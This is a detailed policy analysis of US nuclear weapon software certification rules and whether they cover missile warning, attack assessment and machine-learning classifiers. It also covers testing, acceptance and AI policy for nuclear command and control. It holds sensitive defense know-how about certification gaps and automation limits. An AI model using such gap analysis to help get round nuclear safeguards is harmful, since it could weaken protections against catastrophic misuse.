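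The attachment allows continuous delivery for software in a nuclear weapon system unless the software requires an NSCCA or an NSATE. This excludes more software than the phrase "nuclear critical" suggests. For example, a navigation unit that needs an NSATE cannot receive continuous updates, even if it never handles a critical signal.

For software that remains eligible, the program office should design the weapon system so that:

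- the nuclear critical software runs on a separate processor, or in memory that the operating system strictly partitions;
- it accepts no data or commands from the continuously updated software;
- it sends out status information automatically over a one-way physical connection;
- any critical signal that leaves its immediate control is encrypted, and the outside software cannot decrypt it.

The third condition rules out a display that queries the nuclear critical software for its status, because the query is itself an input that a faulty or malicious update could change. A shared data bus with a controller managing the traffic does not count as one-way either.

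The first release still goes through the full certification process. The independent verification team reviews the design, the release process and the overall plan for regression testing. After that, the regression tests must run automatically on every release, focusing on interfaces and shared hardware such as network controllers. If the tests take too long, the program office should add resources rather than cut tests.

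Once the Safety Center and the verification team agree that the weapon system follows this design, the Safety Center should allow regular updates without certifying each one. It can still order a new NSCCA or NSATE of unchanged nuclear critical code if enough changes have accumulated around it.

A display of weapon status would be a poor candidate, even though it only receives information, because the surety instruction requires safety design certification for any item whose failure could degrade an operator's ability to monitor the weapon. A maintenance log or a map without weapon data would be a more plausible choice. Frequent updates to anything closer to the weapon, including a machine learning component that engineers retrain, would have to go through the ordinary process.

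### The F-35A and the B61-12 bomb

A successful test can still leave an aircraft far from full certification, as the F-35A fighter shows. The F-35 Joint Program Office's *F-35A Completes Key Milestone with release of B61-12 Joint Test Assemblies (JTAs)* (October 4, 2021) reports that two aircraft from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada had recently completed a Full Weapon System Demonstration with test versions of the B61-12. The U.S. Air Force's *F-35A complete 5th generation fighter test milestone* describes this flight as the end of on-aircraft testing for the initial certification. The Departments of Defense and Energy still had to review the data, and the aircraft still needed operational certification.

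Certification followed about two years later, on October 12, 2023, according to a program office spokesman cited by Defence Today. The outlet adds that the United States had promised its NATO allies to finish by January 2024. The press reported the certification the following March, in articles such as Newdick's *F-35A Is Officially Certified For Nuclear Strike* (2024). These accounts do not break down the two years, so it is unclear how much of the time was spent analyzing test data, completing the other design components or preparing the first unit.

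Press descriptions of the result also vary. Newsweek wrote that F-35As operated by many NATO countries had received certification, while Defence Today referred to "certain" aircraft. The narrower wording fits the Air Force process better, because certification of a type depends on its first unit, and other units must pass their own inspections. Before an ally may use US nuclear weapons, the Air Force must also confirm that the ally's systems, equipment and procedures meet the same criteria. On March 4, 2024, the Department of the Air Force also amended the European supplement to its surety instruction to support F-35 operations.

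The same process applies to weapon systems still in development. The certification instruction names Sentinel, the planned successor to Minuteman III, alongside the F-16 and B-52 as a type that needs a compatibility statement, but this does not show how far Sentinel has progressed through the process. Launch facilities and launch control centers count as part of an intercontinental missile system, so their software falls under the missile's certification. The B-21 bomber and the Long Range Standoff missile, a nuclear cruise missile for bombers, would follow the route for aircraft and air-launched missiles, with tests of the monitor and control system where the Nuclear Weapons Center and Sandia consider them necessary.

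## Whether the rules reach missile warning and attack assessment

The certification process starts with an impact statement for software that might affect certification. An office that develops missile warning software must first decide whether it has a reason to file one. Under the public rules it usually doesn't, as long as a person decides how to respond to the warning before anything happens to a weapon. The Air Force's criteria begin to apply when warning output enters a weapon system directly, as data or as a command. Classified directives could change this conclusion, and the Air Force Safety Center makes the final decision on which of its criteria apply.

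### What counts as a nuclear weapon system

The Department of Defense counts "associated support equipment" as part of a nuclear weapon system, along with the weapon and its means of delivery. "Associated" is loose enough that one could argue the phrase covers a radar, since bomber crews might take off because the radar has reported an attack.

Other wording makes that reading hard to defend. The Department of the Air Force's manual for whole weapon systems uses almost the same definition but limits it to "specialized" support equipment. Warning radars and satellites are not specialized for any one weapon, and some of the satellites also provide regional warning of shorter-range missiles. The Department of Defense also ties its definition of surety to the stockpile-to-target sequence, the steps a weapon goes through from storage to delivery, which do not include detecting another country's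 missile.

The Department of Defense also treats nuclear command and control (NC2) as separate from nuclear weapon systems. When it assigns its testing director to report on survivability, it lists "nuclear weapon systems, and NC2 systems" as different items. The department defines NC2 as the President's "exercise of authority and direction" over nuclear operations through established command lines.

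Warning does not fit that definition well either, because a satellite reporting a launch is not exercising anyone's authority. But the U.S. Air Force, in its 2014 instruction on NC3, counted situation monitoring as one of the five functions of the Nuclear Command and Control System. Air Force usage therefore places warning within command and control, although under a strict reading of the department's own definition it falls on neither side.

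In its 2024 instruction, the Department of Defense requires the services to certify software "before conducting nuclear operations", but does not define nuclear operations. Its 2014 manual has a narrower phrase, "operations with nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon systems". The newer wording could be read as including the crews who watch for an attack, but it is probably not a deliberate extension to warning, because the 2024 instruction also defines certification as a finding that people and equipment can safely perform "assigned nuclear weapon functions and missions".

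### Command and control in the Air Force criteria

The "Command and Control Communications" part of the manual for whole weapon systems applies only to ground-launched missiles, and it starts at the launch control point, the center from which a crew monitors and launches them. In it, the Department of the Air Force sets requirements for the control point, its links to the missiles and its links to code devices. For example, each control point must be able to inhibit action if an unauthorized critical signal goes out, and at least one location besides the primary control point must monitor the critical status of the launch sites. None of the requirements concerns how an order reaches the crew or the information, such as missile warning, that led the President to give it.

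Elsewhere, the manual treats the command system as an outside source of authorization. A weapon system must block use of the weapon until it receives authorization "through the command and control system", and the information that unlocks the weapon must arrive securely through command channels. The separation is not complete. In a note to its numerical limits, the department tells evaluators to treat an aircraft weapon's authorization device as part of the command and control function, even though the device may be built into the weapon. But this overlap occurs where the weapon receives authorization, far from the sensors.

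### The case that warning lies outside

The best argument that the rules exclude missile warning and attack assessment is that critical signals, as the Department of the Air Force defines them, "flow from human intent". The satellite that detects a launch, the computer that matches it with a radar track and the officer who calls it a threat all come before that intent. A false alarm could cause the President to give an order, but the department uses "human intent" to mean the action of an authorized person, whatever the reason for it.

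This argument depends on the software's position, not on how much harm it could do, so it fails if nobody acts between the warning and the weapon. It also does not settle the scope of the criteria by itself, because they cover software that only monitors a weapon, even though monitoring is not a critical signal. Software can therefore be subject to the criteria without being on the path from human intent to a critical function.

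A second argument is that nuclear command and control appears to have its own classified directive, DoDD S-5210.81, so the surety program presumably does not cover it. The Department of Defense states that the safety, security and control of nuclear weapon systems are of paramount importance, then adds that the same is true of nuclear command and control, "in accordance with DoDD S-5210.81". The department's 2014 manual has a similar pair of sentences.

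The reference to S-5210.81 shows that command and control has rules beyond the public surety documents, but it does not rule out surety rules that apply to missile warning. The department issued the 2024 surety instruction partly under the policy in that classified directive, whose title covers the command and control, safety and security of US nuclear weapons. The directive therefore guides the surety program too, and it could apply similar standards to weapons and to command systems. It is also unclear whether the directive mentions warning at all.

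The Air Force's division of work is better evidence. In 2014 the Air Force made its Chief of Safety responsible for ensuring that nuclear weapon systems met the surety standards, and its space policy office responsible for advocating for space-based missile warning and its critical ground elements. Its list of documents governing the safety and security of NC3 systems did not include the surety directive or the Air Force's own surety manuals. The list comes from an old edition, and leaving those documents off it does not exempt NC3 systems from them. Still, the Air Force does not seem to have expected its weapon safety staff to certify warning systems.

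### The mission planning exemption

A note on mission planning software is the closest the public criteria come to covering software that informs a decision. Planners use this software to prepare an aircraft's mission, including its targets. The Department of the Air Force exempts it from safety design certification because "the operator establishes human intent by entering targeting data into the nuclear weapon system".

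Mission planning software supplies target coordinates, and an error in it could send a weapon to the wrong place, yet the Air Force relies on the person who enters the data. There is an appealing argument that relying on a person should also be enough for missile warning software, which only helps someone decide whether to give an order.

This reasoning has two problems. The note covers only aircraft mission planning, so it can support an argument about missile warning but cannot exempt missile warning. The person's role also differs. An operator entering coordinates can compare them with an authorized target list, whereas officers assessing an attack may have only a few minutes, and much of what they could check the assessment against comes from the same network.

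The note also supports the opposite conclusion. If the criteria applied only to software inside a bomber or missile, the Air Force would have had no need to exempt a planning program that runs somewhere else. It apparently thought the criteria might otherwise cover software that supplies data to a weapon system. On that reading, such software is exempt because a person enters the data, and the exemption would no longer make sense if the software entered the data itself.

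### The case for partial reach

Paragraph 2.2.1 of the software manual covers software that handles data to "target", "authorize" or "monitor", among other functions. Each of these words could describe part of what a warning system does. An attack assessment may influence which targets the President chooses and whether the President authorizes a strike. Nuclear detonation sensors literally "monitor the use of a nuclear weapon", because they detect the explosion.

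The context rules out most of this. Paragraph 2.2 limits the criteria to "nuclear weapon system software", and paragraph 2.2.1 depends on the explanations in the manual's chapter on critical signals. In that chapter, the Department of the Air Force explains authorization as entering a code into a Permissive Action Link or similar mechanism, which is different from advising the President. The chapter does not explain "monitor", but the detailed requirements for monitoring concern the status of the weapon being controlled, such as whether it is safe or prearmed, rather than the detection of a foreign warhead exploding. The meaning of "target" is harder to narrow, as the mission planning exemption shows.

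The narrower explanation of authorization and the command and control requirements, which start at the launch control point, suggest that coverage begins with the equipment that receives an Emergency Action Message. However, because the message authorizes action with nuclear weapons, one could argue that all the software carrying it handles data to authorize the use of a weapon. The criteria would then extend up the command chain, and warning software connected to the message system would be only one step outside their coverage.

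Paragraph 2.2.5, the interface clause, adds software that is outside the other categories but interfaces with software inside them. Without a limit, the clause would cover much of the military's communications. If a warning computer feeds a command post, the command post feeds a message system, and the message system feeds a launch control center, then each program interfaces with the next.

The clause reaches only one step, because it applies to software that interfaces with the "previous categories", meaning the four paragraphs before it. Software covered only by the clause itself is not in those categories. If the launch control software is in one of them, the clause could cover the message system that connects to it, but it would not cover the command post or the warning computer. There is a further argument for excluding the message system, since the interfacing program must also count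 as nuclear weapon system software.

When this clause applies, the Department of the Air Force normally asks only for regression testing of the connection, although an NSCCA of modified software would also have to examine the programs connected to that software.

The Air Force requires certified software to check the data it receives from uncertified equipment. Those checks would catch a garbled warning message but not a properly formed false alarm.

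The manual is unclear about whether its general software requirements apply to all interfacing software. If they do, complying with the interface clause could be much more expensive. One sentence applies the requirements to everything listed in the manual's second chapter, which would include interfacing software. The next applies them to software that undergoes an NSATE or NSCCA, which interfacing software often would not. An office whose software is covered only by the interface clause should ask the Safety Center which sentence governs.

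The second surety standard permits a deliberate launch or release "when directed by competent authority". "Competent" most naturally means legally entitled to give the order, not well informed, so the standard probably does not require protection against false warnings. One could argue, however, that an authority misled by a false alarm is not competent. The Department of Defense defines deliberate unauthorized use to include a detonation "not authorized by the President", which would not cover a strike that a President authorized because of a computer fault.

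The other standards don't fill this gap. A launch ordered in response to a false alarm would not be inadvertent, so the third standard does not cover it. The fourth, in its 2024 wording, concerns unauthorized digital actions that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to an unauthorized launch. If an intruder broke into the warning system and faked an attack, and the President responded with a valid order, the launch would be authorized, so the fourth standard, read literally, would not cover the intrusion.

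The four surety standards are a more serious obstacle to covering missile warning than the definition of a weapon system. Even if a surety group agreed to study the warning network, it would have trouble finding a standard that a false alarm violated, because none of the four covers what led to a valid order.

The Department of the Air Force excludes from its nuclear risk rules certain hazards that cannot result in a nuclear yield or the spread of nuclear material. This exclusion does not by itself show that the rules cover missile warning. A false warning would fall outside the exclusion because it could contribute to a nuclear yield, but the passage only separates the nuclear risks of a nuclear weapon system from its ordinary ones, and does not make every possible cause of nuclear war a weapon system risk.

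The software manual, the manual for whole weapon systems and the main surety instruction all apply to the Space Force until it issues its own guidance. The Space Force operates missile warning satellites but no bombers or nuclear missiles, so its inclusion might suggest that the Air Force wanted the criteria to cover missile warning.

The inclusion of the Space Force is weak evidence that the rules cover missile warning. Under the same standard note, references to Airmen also apply to Guardians (members of the Space Force), and references to wings apply to their Space Force equivalents. This extends the rules to another group of people without adding to their subject. The software manual still applies to organizations that design, develop, modify, evaluate, operate or acquire Air Force *nuclear weapon systems*. Including the Space Force also has a use unrelated to warning, because the Department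 of the Air Force's surety policy directive gives the department's space acquisition office, along with its main acquisition office, oversight of the acquisition of nuclear delivery systems.

### Five cases

The table applies these readings to four possible uses of warning software and, for comparison, to a security system that the criteria do cover.

| Case | Do the public criteria apply? | Likely verification |
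|---|---|---|
| Advisory display of possible launches | No, unless it connects to weapon control software or shares its memory | None for a separate display |
| Fused attack assessment sent to a conference | No | None under these criteria |
| Warning output that changes force posture automatically | Only if it sends data or commands into a weapon system | From regression testing to NSCCA, depending on the command |
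| Warning output that fills in targeting data | Yes, if it writes the data directly into a weapon system | At least NSATE, probably NSCCA |
| Learned intrusion detector at a weapon storage site | Yes, with exceptions for some commercial or separately approved products | NSATE if guards take part, NSCCA if they don't |

**An advisory display** at a warning center falls outside paragraph 2.2 because it shows people what the sensors may have detected, and nothing in a weapon system receives its output. The same display in a launch control center would also fall outside the paragraph if it ran on its own computer with no connection to the weapon controls. If it shared unpartitioned memory with nuclear critical software, the Department of the Air Force would recommend an NSCCA, whatever the display was for. The NSCCA would not be meant to show that the warnings on the screen were accurate.

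**A fused attack assessment** matters far more, because the officers and leaders in the conference may rely on it when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The public criteria still do not cover it, because it goes to people, who can question it, reject it or wait for more data, and any order they give starts a new chain. This would be true even if a neural network produced the assessment, or if the participants had so little time that they nearly always accepted it. The criteria depend on a human action and do not test how much independent thought went into it. Any protection against leaders deferring to software would have to come from other rules.

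Whether the criteria apply to **an automatic change of posture** depends on what receives the software's output. If the software sounds an alarm and crews run to their aircraft, the criteria do not apply, because the output went to people. If it sends a command to equipment in a weapon system, for instance to start aligning a missile's guidance, the interface clause probably applies. The weapon system's program office would then have to consider how the new connection affects the system's certification.

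The Department of the Air Force's design criteria for ground-launched missiles allow only the authorization and launch controls to authorize a launch, start a launch sequence or ignite the motors. They also require that a prearm signal come only from human intent. A warning program directly connected to these functions would therefore violate the criteria, even if the program had been verified.

Even an intermediate step, such as supplying power to a loaded weapon, would be difficult to automate. The limit for inadvertent power at the warhead or bomb interface is one in 10,000 over each delivery vehicle's lifetime, which averages about one in 300,000 per year over 30 years. If a warning program switched on the power automatically and evaluators counted its false alarms as faults, its false alarm rate would have to be at least that low. A designer could not easily promise such a rate, because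 Strategic Command has conceded that it can never eliminate anomalous warning reports.

The criteria are more favorable to automation that makes a weapon safe. Software may send a safing command without waiting for a person. If a warning of an incoming missile automatically triggered that command for a weapon at the threatened base, the program that triggered it would need an NSCCA. A false alarm would disarm a weapon that the President might need, but the Air Force would treat that mainly as a reliability problem.

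Warning software most clearly comes within the criteria when it **fills in targeting data**. If an attack assessment showed that some enemy silos had already launched their missiles, a program could replace those silos on a target list. If the program only recommended the change and an aircraft operator entered the new coordinates, the mission planning exemption would be a good analogy.

If the program wrote the coordinates directly into the weapon system, the reason for the exemption would no longer apply. The Department of the Air Force protects targeting data as a critical signal and recommends an NSATE for software that carries those data within the delivery platform. Its definition of nuclear critical software includes any software that directly affects the contents of a critical signal. A program that chose the coordinates would seem to meet that definition and need an NSCCA.

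The exemption may not cover a program whose operator only presses "accept" on a prefilled list. It refers to "entering" data, and pressing one button is a weak form of entry, particularly if the list is long. The data would also pass directly from the program to the weapon system. It is safer to assume that the criteria apply, both here and to any program that prepares targets for land-based missiles, because the exemption mentions only aircraft and the Department of the Air Force defines "critical" to include targeting ground-launched weapons.

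A machine-learning intrusion detector at a storage site does much the same technical job as a missile warning classifier, detecting rare hostile events in noisy sensor data. The Department of the Air Force's safety design criteria do apply to the detector, because the department lists security systems among the essential facility systems and requires them to comply. The software manual covers software developed specifically to control such systems.

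The recommended level of verification depends on whether a guard decides how to respond to the detector's alarm. If a guard does, the detector contributes to security with human interaction, and the Department of the Air Force recommends an NSATE. If the detector identifies an intruder and locks the doors on its own, the Department recommends the stricter NSCCA. In either case, the software must produce both audible and visual alarms. When an essential facility system has to operate a component for safety, the Department requires it to do so automatically, which may put some pressure on designers to choose the stricter option.

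A program office might avoid this work by buying a commercial product that qualifies for one of the exclusions for facility software. Training the detector on footage from one site would probably disqualify it from the exclusion for built-in software, because the Air Force counts parameters as software and that site's device would no longer match the others. Such training would also make it harder to show that a licensed product had been on sale for the required five years. A detector would not need an NSATE or NSCCA if the National Security Agency, or another agency acceptable to the Safety Center, had certified or approved it.

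### What the classified texts could change

Four classified documents in the Department of Defense's reference list could affect these answers:

| Document | Subject | Office that answers questions |
|---|---|---|
| DoDD S-5210.81 (2017) | Command and control, safety and security of nuclear weapons | Under Secretary of Defense for Policy |
| Presidential Policy Directive 35 (2015) | The same subjects, at presidential level | Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear Matters |
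| DoDI S-3150.07 (2010, as amended) | Controlling the use of nuclear weapons | Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear Matters |
| DoDI S-5200.16 (2019) | Communications security for nuclear command and control | Department of Defense Chief Information Officer |

The most important possibility is that S-5210.81 or the presidential directive sets safety standards for command and control and defines command and control to include warning. Such a standard could require protection against false warnings, which the four public standards do not. A classified rule might also make some official's authority depend on a particular warning assessment. The software behind that assessment would then help determine whether an authority was "competent", which would make the argument from the second standard much stronger. There is no public evidence that either provision exists.

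The answers on the advisory display and the conference are the least certain, because they rest on the absence of a public rule and a single sentence in a classified directive could reverse them. The answers on targeting data and the storage site rest on published requirements, which a classified directive is more likely to add to than to remove.

To settle whether the rules apply, an office whose warning software will connect directly to a weapon system can ask that system's program office to describe the connection in an impact statement. The reviewers would then either list the certification work required or issue a "no impact" letter, which would at least put the answer in writing.

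## What governs warning software instead

An office can't freely change its missile warning software, even when that software falls outside the nuclear surety rules. For example, engineers might rewrite the program that rejects clutter in infrared satellite data so that it mistakes fewer glints of sunlight for missiles. Several organizations would have a say before warning crews could rely on the new version.

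| Check | What it examines | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Network change control | Effect of a change on the ITW/AA network and its procedures | Boards under Strategic Command and NORAD rules |
| Data certification | Whether a sensor's data may enter the network | Strategic Command |
| System acceptance | Whether the system meets its requirements and the unit is ready to run it | Normally the Space Force commander whose command will operate it |
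| NC3 certification | Whether Air Force nuclear communications equipment performs as expected | Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center |
| Operational testing | Whether the system works in realistic use | The Pentagon's test office reports but does not approve |
| System safety review | Risk of accidents | Program office, with higher officials accepting larger risks |
| Cybersecurity authorization | Risk of intrusion or disruption | An authorizing official |

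None of these checks has a public numerical limit on false or missed warnings. Some of the performance criteria behind them are classified, so unpublished limits may exist.

### Changing and testing a live network

In 2011, Strategic Command made its Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office responsible for making sure that warning data reached the President and other users as the Joint Chiefs of Staff required. According to Hayes, the office relied on operations review boards and configuration control boards to keep "strict control" of the network's architecture and operating procedures. Configuration control means keeping a record of the approved version of every component and allowing no change without the board's agreement.

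Strategic Command and NORAD each issued a rule that year on "mission integrity, change control management and test control" for ITW/AA. The identical titles suggest the two commands run a single process, which would make sense for a network that also warns Canada. Some of the offices have probably changed since, because Strategic Command handed its space operations to a re-established US Space Command in 2019.

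A separate Strategic Command office certified infrared satellite data for use in both ITW/AA and the regional Theater Event System. The control station at Buckley serves both, so a new clutter filter there could affect both kinds of warning. A brightness threshold that suits regional commanders, who tolerate more false reports, could be too low for strategic warning. A board reviewing the filter would therefore need to know which reports it affects.

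The 21st Space Wing's *Operations Maintenance Scheduling* (2017) describes how new software reached the warning radars for testing. The wing ran the radars until the Space Force reorganized it in 2020. Its procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The testers filled in a worksheet listing the test's objectives, procedures, people and equipment. For tests in Categories A and B, they had to coordinate it with the radar site at least six weeks ahead.
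2. The site replied within five working days, explaining how the test would affect its operations and whether it could take part. The squadron commander, or an operations or maintenance officer, had to approve.
3. A test control office reviewed ITW/AA tests at a weekly meeting, and the wing put them on the same schedule as maintenance.
4. On the day, the testers had to contact the site's test manager at least an hour before the start, or the site would cancel.
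5. The site asked the responsible command center for permission 30 minutes before the test and again five minutes before. The center could put the test on hold if real events required the radar.

Full missile warning coverage had first priority in the schedule. Each site had to state how quickly it could return to normal operation if the command center recalled it. One squadron could run a "mass raid" tape, presumably a simulated large attack, every other Wednesday to verify its system. Test data need careful handling on a live network, since the false warning of 1979 began with an exercise scenario.

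These steps protect warning coverage during a test. The wing did not specify what result new software had to achieve; the people who accept the software decide that.

### Acceptance by the Space Force

The Space Force's warning units, except the one at the COBRA DANE radar in Alaska, operate their sensors as part of ITW/AA under a service directive (U.S. Space Force, 2022). New systems and permanent modifications, including software, must go through the process in *System Acceptance* (U.S. Space Force, 2023), which applies to the service's systems generally and does not mention ITW/AA by name.

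A system intended for a combatant command, such as Strategic Command, goes through six steps. It enters the process and then undergoes integrated testing. A fielding decision transfers it from the developer to the field command that will operate it. The unit trains with the system and tries it out during a readiness period. The field command's commander then decides on operational acceptance, though the Space Force's chief operations officer can take over that decision. After acceptance, the service makes the system available to the combatant command.

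For the rewritten clutter filter, testing would normally include an independent evaluation by the Space Training and Readiness Command. The evaluation also covers cybersecurity, with one team working with the program to find weaknesses and another simulating an attack. But the field command's commander can decide that formal testing is unnecessary. In that case, the unit receiving the software only has to provide a "commander's estimate" that it is ready.

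The commander can accept the filter, reject it or accept it "with liens". A lien records a criterion that the system has not met and names someone to fix it. The filter could enter service with a known weakness, for example in a rare kind of solar glare. With rare exceptions, the most serious deficiencies are supposed to be cleared before acceptance. These include faults that "critically restrict" a unit's combat readiness and have no workaround. Missed launches would probably qualify, but occasional false alarms are a less clear case because operators might count a second sensor as the workaround.

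A plan written for each system sets the acceptance criteria. The U.S. Space Force requires the plan to cover operational objectives, reliability, dependability and the resources for sustained operation. It sets no limit on wrong reports that applies to all systems, and it does not require anything like an NSCCA, which includes line-by-line inspection and a search for sabotage.

Routine maintenance that preserves existing performance, such as a software patch, needs no new acceptance decision. Retraining a neural network to improve detection would clearly be a modification. If an aging sensor's output drifts and engineers retrain the network to restore its original accuracy, they could argue that this only preserves existing performance, although the network might now behave differently on other inputs. The program manager, the field command and the unit would have to decide among themselves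 whether such retraining is a modification.

Two faster routes also exist. "Early use" allows operations with a system that is still in development, and "rapid deployment" shortens the process for urgent needs. Both require the chief operations officer's approval. A further exception allows a ground system undergoing trials to control satellites already in service when testing requires it. New ground software for warning satellites could need that exception, because launch detection must continue while engineers test it.

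### The Air Force's NC3 instruction

The U.S. Air Force's April 2019 instruction on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) groups the service's nuclear communications equipment into a single "weapon system", the AN/USQ-225, which consists of radios, terminals, messaging systems and conferencing systems. The instruction explicitly excludes early warning radars from this system, though it treats them as necessary for nuclear command and control as a whole. It replaced a 2014 instruction, and a commercial standards catalogue still listed it in June 2026, which is modest evidence that it remains current.

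A review board run by the Air Force NC3 Center first validates proposed changes to the AN/USQ-225. A configuration control board, chaired by the Nuclear Weapons Center's NC3 directorate, then manages the approved baseline. Its members come from operations, maintenance, sustainment, safety and testing. The directorate also certifies "mission worthiness", based on a technical assessment that the equipment will perform "in a known and understood manner".

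That would be a demanding standard for a neural network, but it applies to the conferencing equipment NORAD uses to deliver its assessment, not to the software that helps produce that assessment. A change to warning software would involve the directorate mainly if it affected a connection, because the directorate has to define the interfaces between the AN/USQ-225 and outside sensors. A new message format would therefore need its attention, but a new clutter filter that produced messages in the old format might not.

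The 2019 edition also predates the Space Force, which the United States created eight months later from Air Force Space Command. The instruction assigns duties to the old command and does not name the new service, so a Space Force program office should get written agreement on which duties it has inherited.

Above the Air Force, a council created by law oversees NC3 across the Department of Defense. Its co-chairs are the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The Under Secretary also approves the safety rules for nuclear weapon systems, and so has authority over both weapons and warning, even though the certification procedures are separate.

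### How officials measure performance

Strategic Command's public measure of strategic warning is how much of a defined threat area sensors cover. Under the 2011 instruction, the manager of each type of sensor rates it green if it covers at least 75 percent of the area, yellow if it covers 25 to 74.9 percent, and red below that. The command uses the infrared and radar ratings to judge how well it can detect a launch with both types of sensor.

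Even if infrared sensors and radars are both rated green, much of the area may be covered by only one of them. If each covers 75 percent, they may miss different parts, and the overlap could be as little as half the area. Coverage also doesn't measure how well the software interprets sensor data, so a clutter filter that reported every glint as a missile would presumably not change the rating.

Strategic Command had ten measures of effectiveness for regional warning, all redacted. Hayes thinks they cover things like message delays, the time needed to get confirmation from a second kind of sensor, and how much warning remains before impact. To guard against mistaken reports, the regional system requires an operator to take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce this to one, which saves time but weakens the check when a false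 report could do the most harm. If faulty equipment keeps generating errors, the site can shut off its reporting until someone fixes the problem.

The military calculates a reliability figure for part of NC3. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes Strategic Command's 2020 rules for testing nuclear weapon systems, which include NC3 in the testing and call for quantifying the reliability of command and control procedures. The rules are meant to produce planning figures, such as a weapon's reliability and accuracy, for estimating the damage a strike would do. They put no limit on the chance that a false warning leads to an order.

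The Joint Staff also assesses NC3 in service through two programs, POLO HAT and PAUL REVERE, and Strategic Command continually evaluates communications. A secret instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff contains the technical criteria for the nuclear command and control system. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) System* (2015) is a controlled document. If an official limit on false or missed strategic warnings exists, the secret criteria are a likely place for it.

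### What inspectors found at the radars

The most detailed public findings on the warning radars concern their upkeep. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2018) released a redacted version of an evaluation completed in September 2016. Inspectors visited five of the six ITW/AA radar sites to assess whether the equipment and buildings were in good enough condition to sustain the mission. The figures for availability and time between failures are redacted.

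The inspectors found that no single Air Force person or organization was responsible for funding, modernizing and sustaining the sites. Different commands hosted different radars, and staff disagreed about which equipment belonged to the weapon system. Site personnel generally included the transmitter, receiver, computers and communications gear, but not the buildings or utilities that kept them running. As a result, it was often unclear who should pay for repairs.

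Some spare parts did not meet the system's specifications, or the Air Force had not catalogued them for its own use. Technicians repaired or altered parts to keep the radars working. An altered part might slightly change the signals that a program receives, so even thorough testing of a classifier on data from one radar might not show how it would perform at a site with different repairs. Strict control of software versions would not reveal that difference.

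DoDD S-5210.81, the classified directive on nuclear command and control, very probably applies to missile warning in some way. The Department of Defense Inspector General cites requirements in that directive, in Presidential Policy Directive 35 and in the Chairman's secret performance criteria when summarizing the evaluation's findings on the radars. The requirements are redacted, so the public text does not show what they cover. Since the inspectors were examining the condition of the radars, the directive's requirement is more likely to concern their availability or performance than the prevention of false warnings.

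The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the developers, reports to Congress on whether major systems are effective, suitable and survivable in realistic use. Testers of missile warning systems can observe ordinary missile tests and space launches, but they have to simulate a large nuclear attack. A good result would therefore be stronger evidence that a system can detect single launches than that it can assess a mass raid through jamming and nuclear explosions.

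### Safety and cybersecurity reviews

MIL-STD-882E, the general system safety standard, is the public document that deals most directly with software that only gives advice. Besides rating the severity of an accident, it asks how much control the software has over the hazard. Three of its categories include information for a human decision-maker:

- Software can display information that requires an operator to take a set action immediately. If a catastrophic accident is possible, developers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing.
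- It can supply information for critical decisions in a system with several independent safeguards. Developers then do the same work without the code analysis.
- It can influence decisions when no operator action is needed to avoid an accident. Developers then analyze only the requirements and architecture, along with the safety testing.

A program office could argue that missile warning belongs in the second category, because infrared sensors and radars check each other. But if a single piece of software combined data from both, an error in it could defeat both safeguards, so the first category would be the more cautious choice.

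The standard defines a mishap in terms of unintentional death, injury or damage. A strike ordered because of a false warning would be intentional, though mistaken, so it might not count as a mishap. A safety engineer could reasonably treat the false warning as the unintended event that leads to the deaths, but the standard does not require that interpretation. It also has no specific limit for nuclear warning, so a program office could meet it by considering only hazards such as electric shock and radiation from a radar.

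Cybersecurity authorization is a separate decision. Under the department's Risk Management Framework, an authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk of operating a system is acceptable. By 2019 the commander of Strategic Command had delegated that authority for specified NC3 systems to the Air Force's intelligence staff, Global Strike Command and Air Force Space Command. In September 2025 the department announced a successor to the framework, with more automation and continuous monitoring.

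Authorization deals with threats such as someone altering the clutter filter or cutting off its data. A filter can be authorized and still be inaccurate. An adversary might also fool it without breaking into any computer, for instance by creating a heat source that resembles a missile. Protecting against that requires performance testing and confirmation by other sensors.

### Machine learning in use

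No machine learning classifier is publicly known to be in operational use for US strategic warning. Strategic Command's instruction refers to "walkers", who Hayes thinks are watch officers moving between consoles to compare information and resolve discrepancies. He sees them as forerunners of a growing role for AI in supporting warning officers. Such software could affect an assessment by selecting which discrepancies to flag to an officer, even though it would not detect missiles itself.

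In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, welcomed AI as a way to handle data and speed up decisions, but said that it must never make nuclear decisions itself. He was describing general policy, not reporting that a particular warning tool had entered service.

In its acceptance process, the Space Force calls a system "fielded" once it has passed from the developer to the operating command, even if the service has not yet accepted it for operations. Experimental and training systems go no further than this stage. An announcement that a unit has fielded an AI tool therefore does not show that crews use it to warn the President. Operational acceptance would be better evidence, although an unfinished tool could enter operations through early use without it.

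### Rules written for AI and autonomy

Congress stated a policy in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section mentions the functioning of weapon systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

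All three mainly concern what happens after or apart from the President's decision, whereas a warning classifier affects the information available before that decision. The section does not list accurate warning as a nuclear safeguard, though one could argue that it is one. The statement of policy also does not create a test for software or name an official to certify it. Congress passes a new defense authorization act every year, so a program office should check later acts for additions.

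Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, has more detailed requirements for design, testing and senior review. Its January 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

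Software that warns an officer of a possible attack does not fit that definition, because it does not engage targets. However, the upgraded radars in California, Greenland and England also supply missile tracks for missile defense. If a classifier's output led an interceptor system to engage without an operator's decision, the directive could apply to that use, but it would still not cover using the classifier to advise NORAD.

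The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review has the broadest wording. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" naturally includes missile warning and attack assessment, so the commitment would prevent software from sending a critical assessment to the President without human involvement. It would still allow a person to rely heavily on a neural network, and it does not specify how accurate the network must be or how much time the person should have to question it. Because the commitment is a policy statement by the Biden administration, a later administration can replace it.

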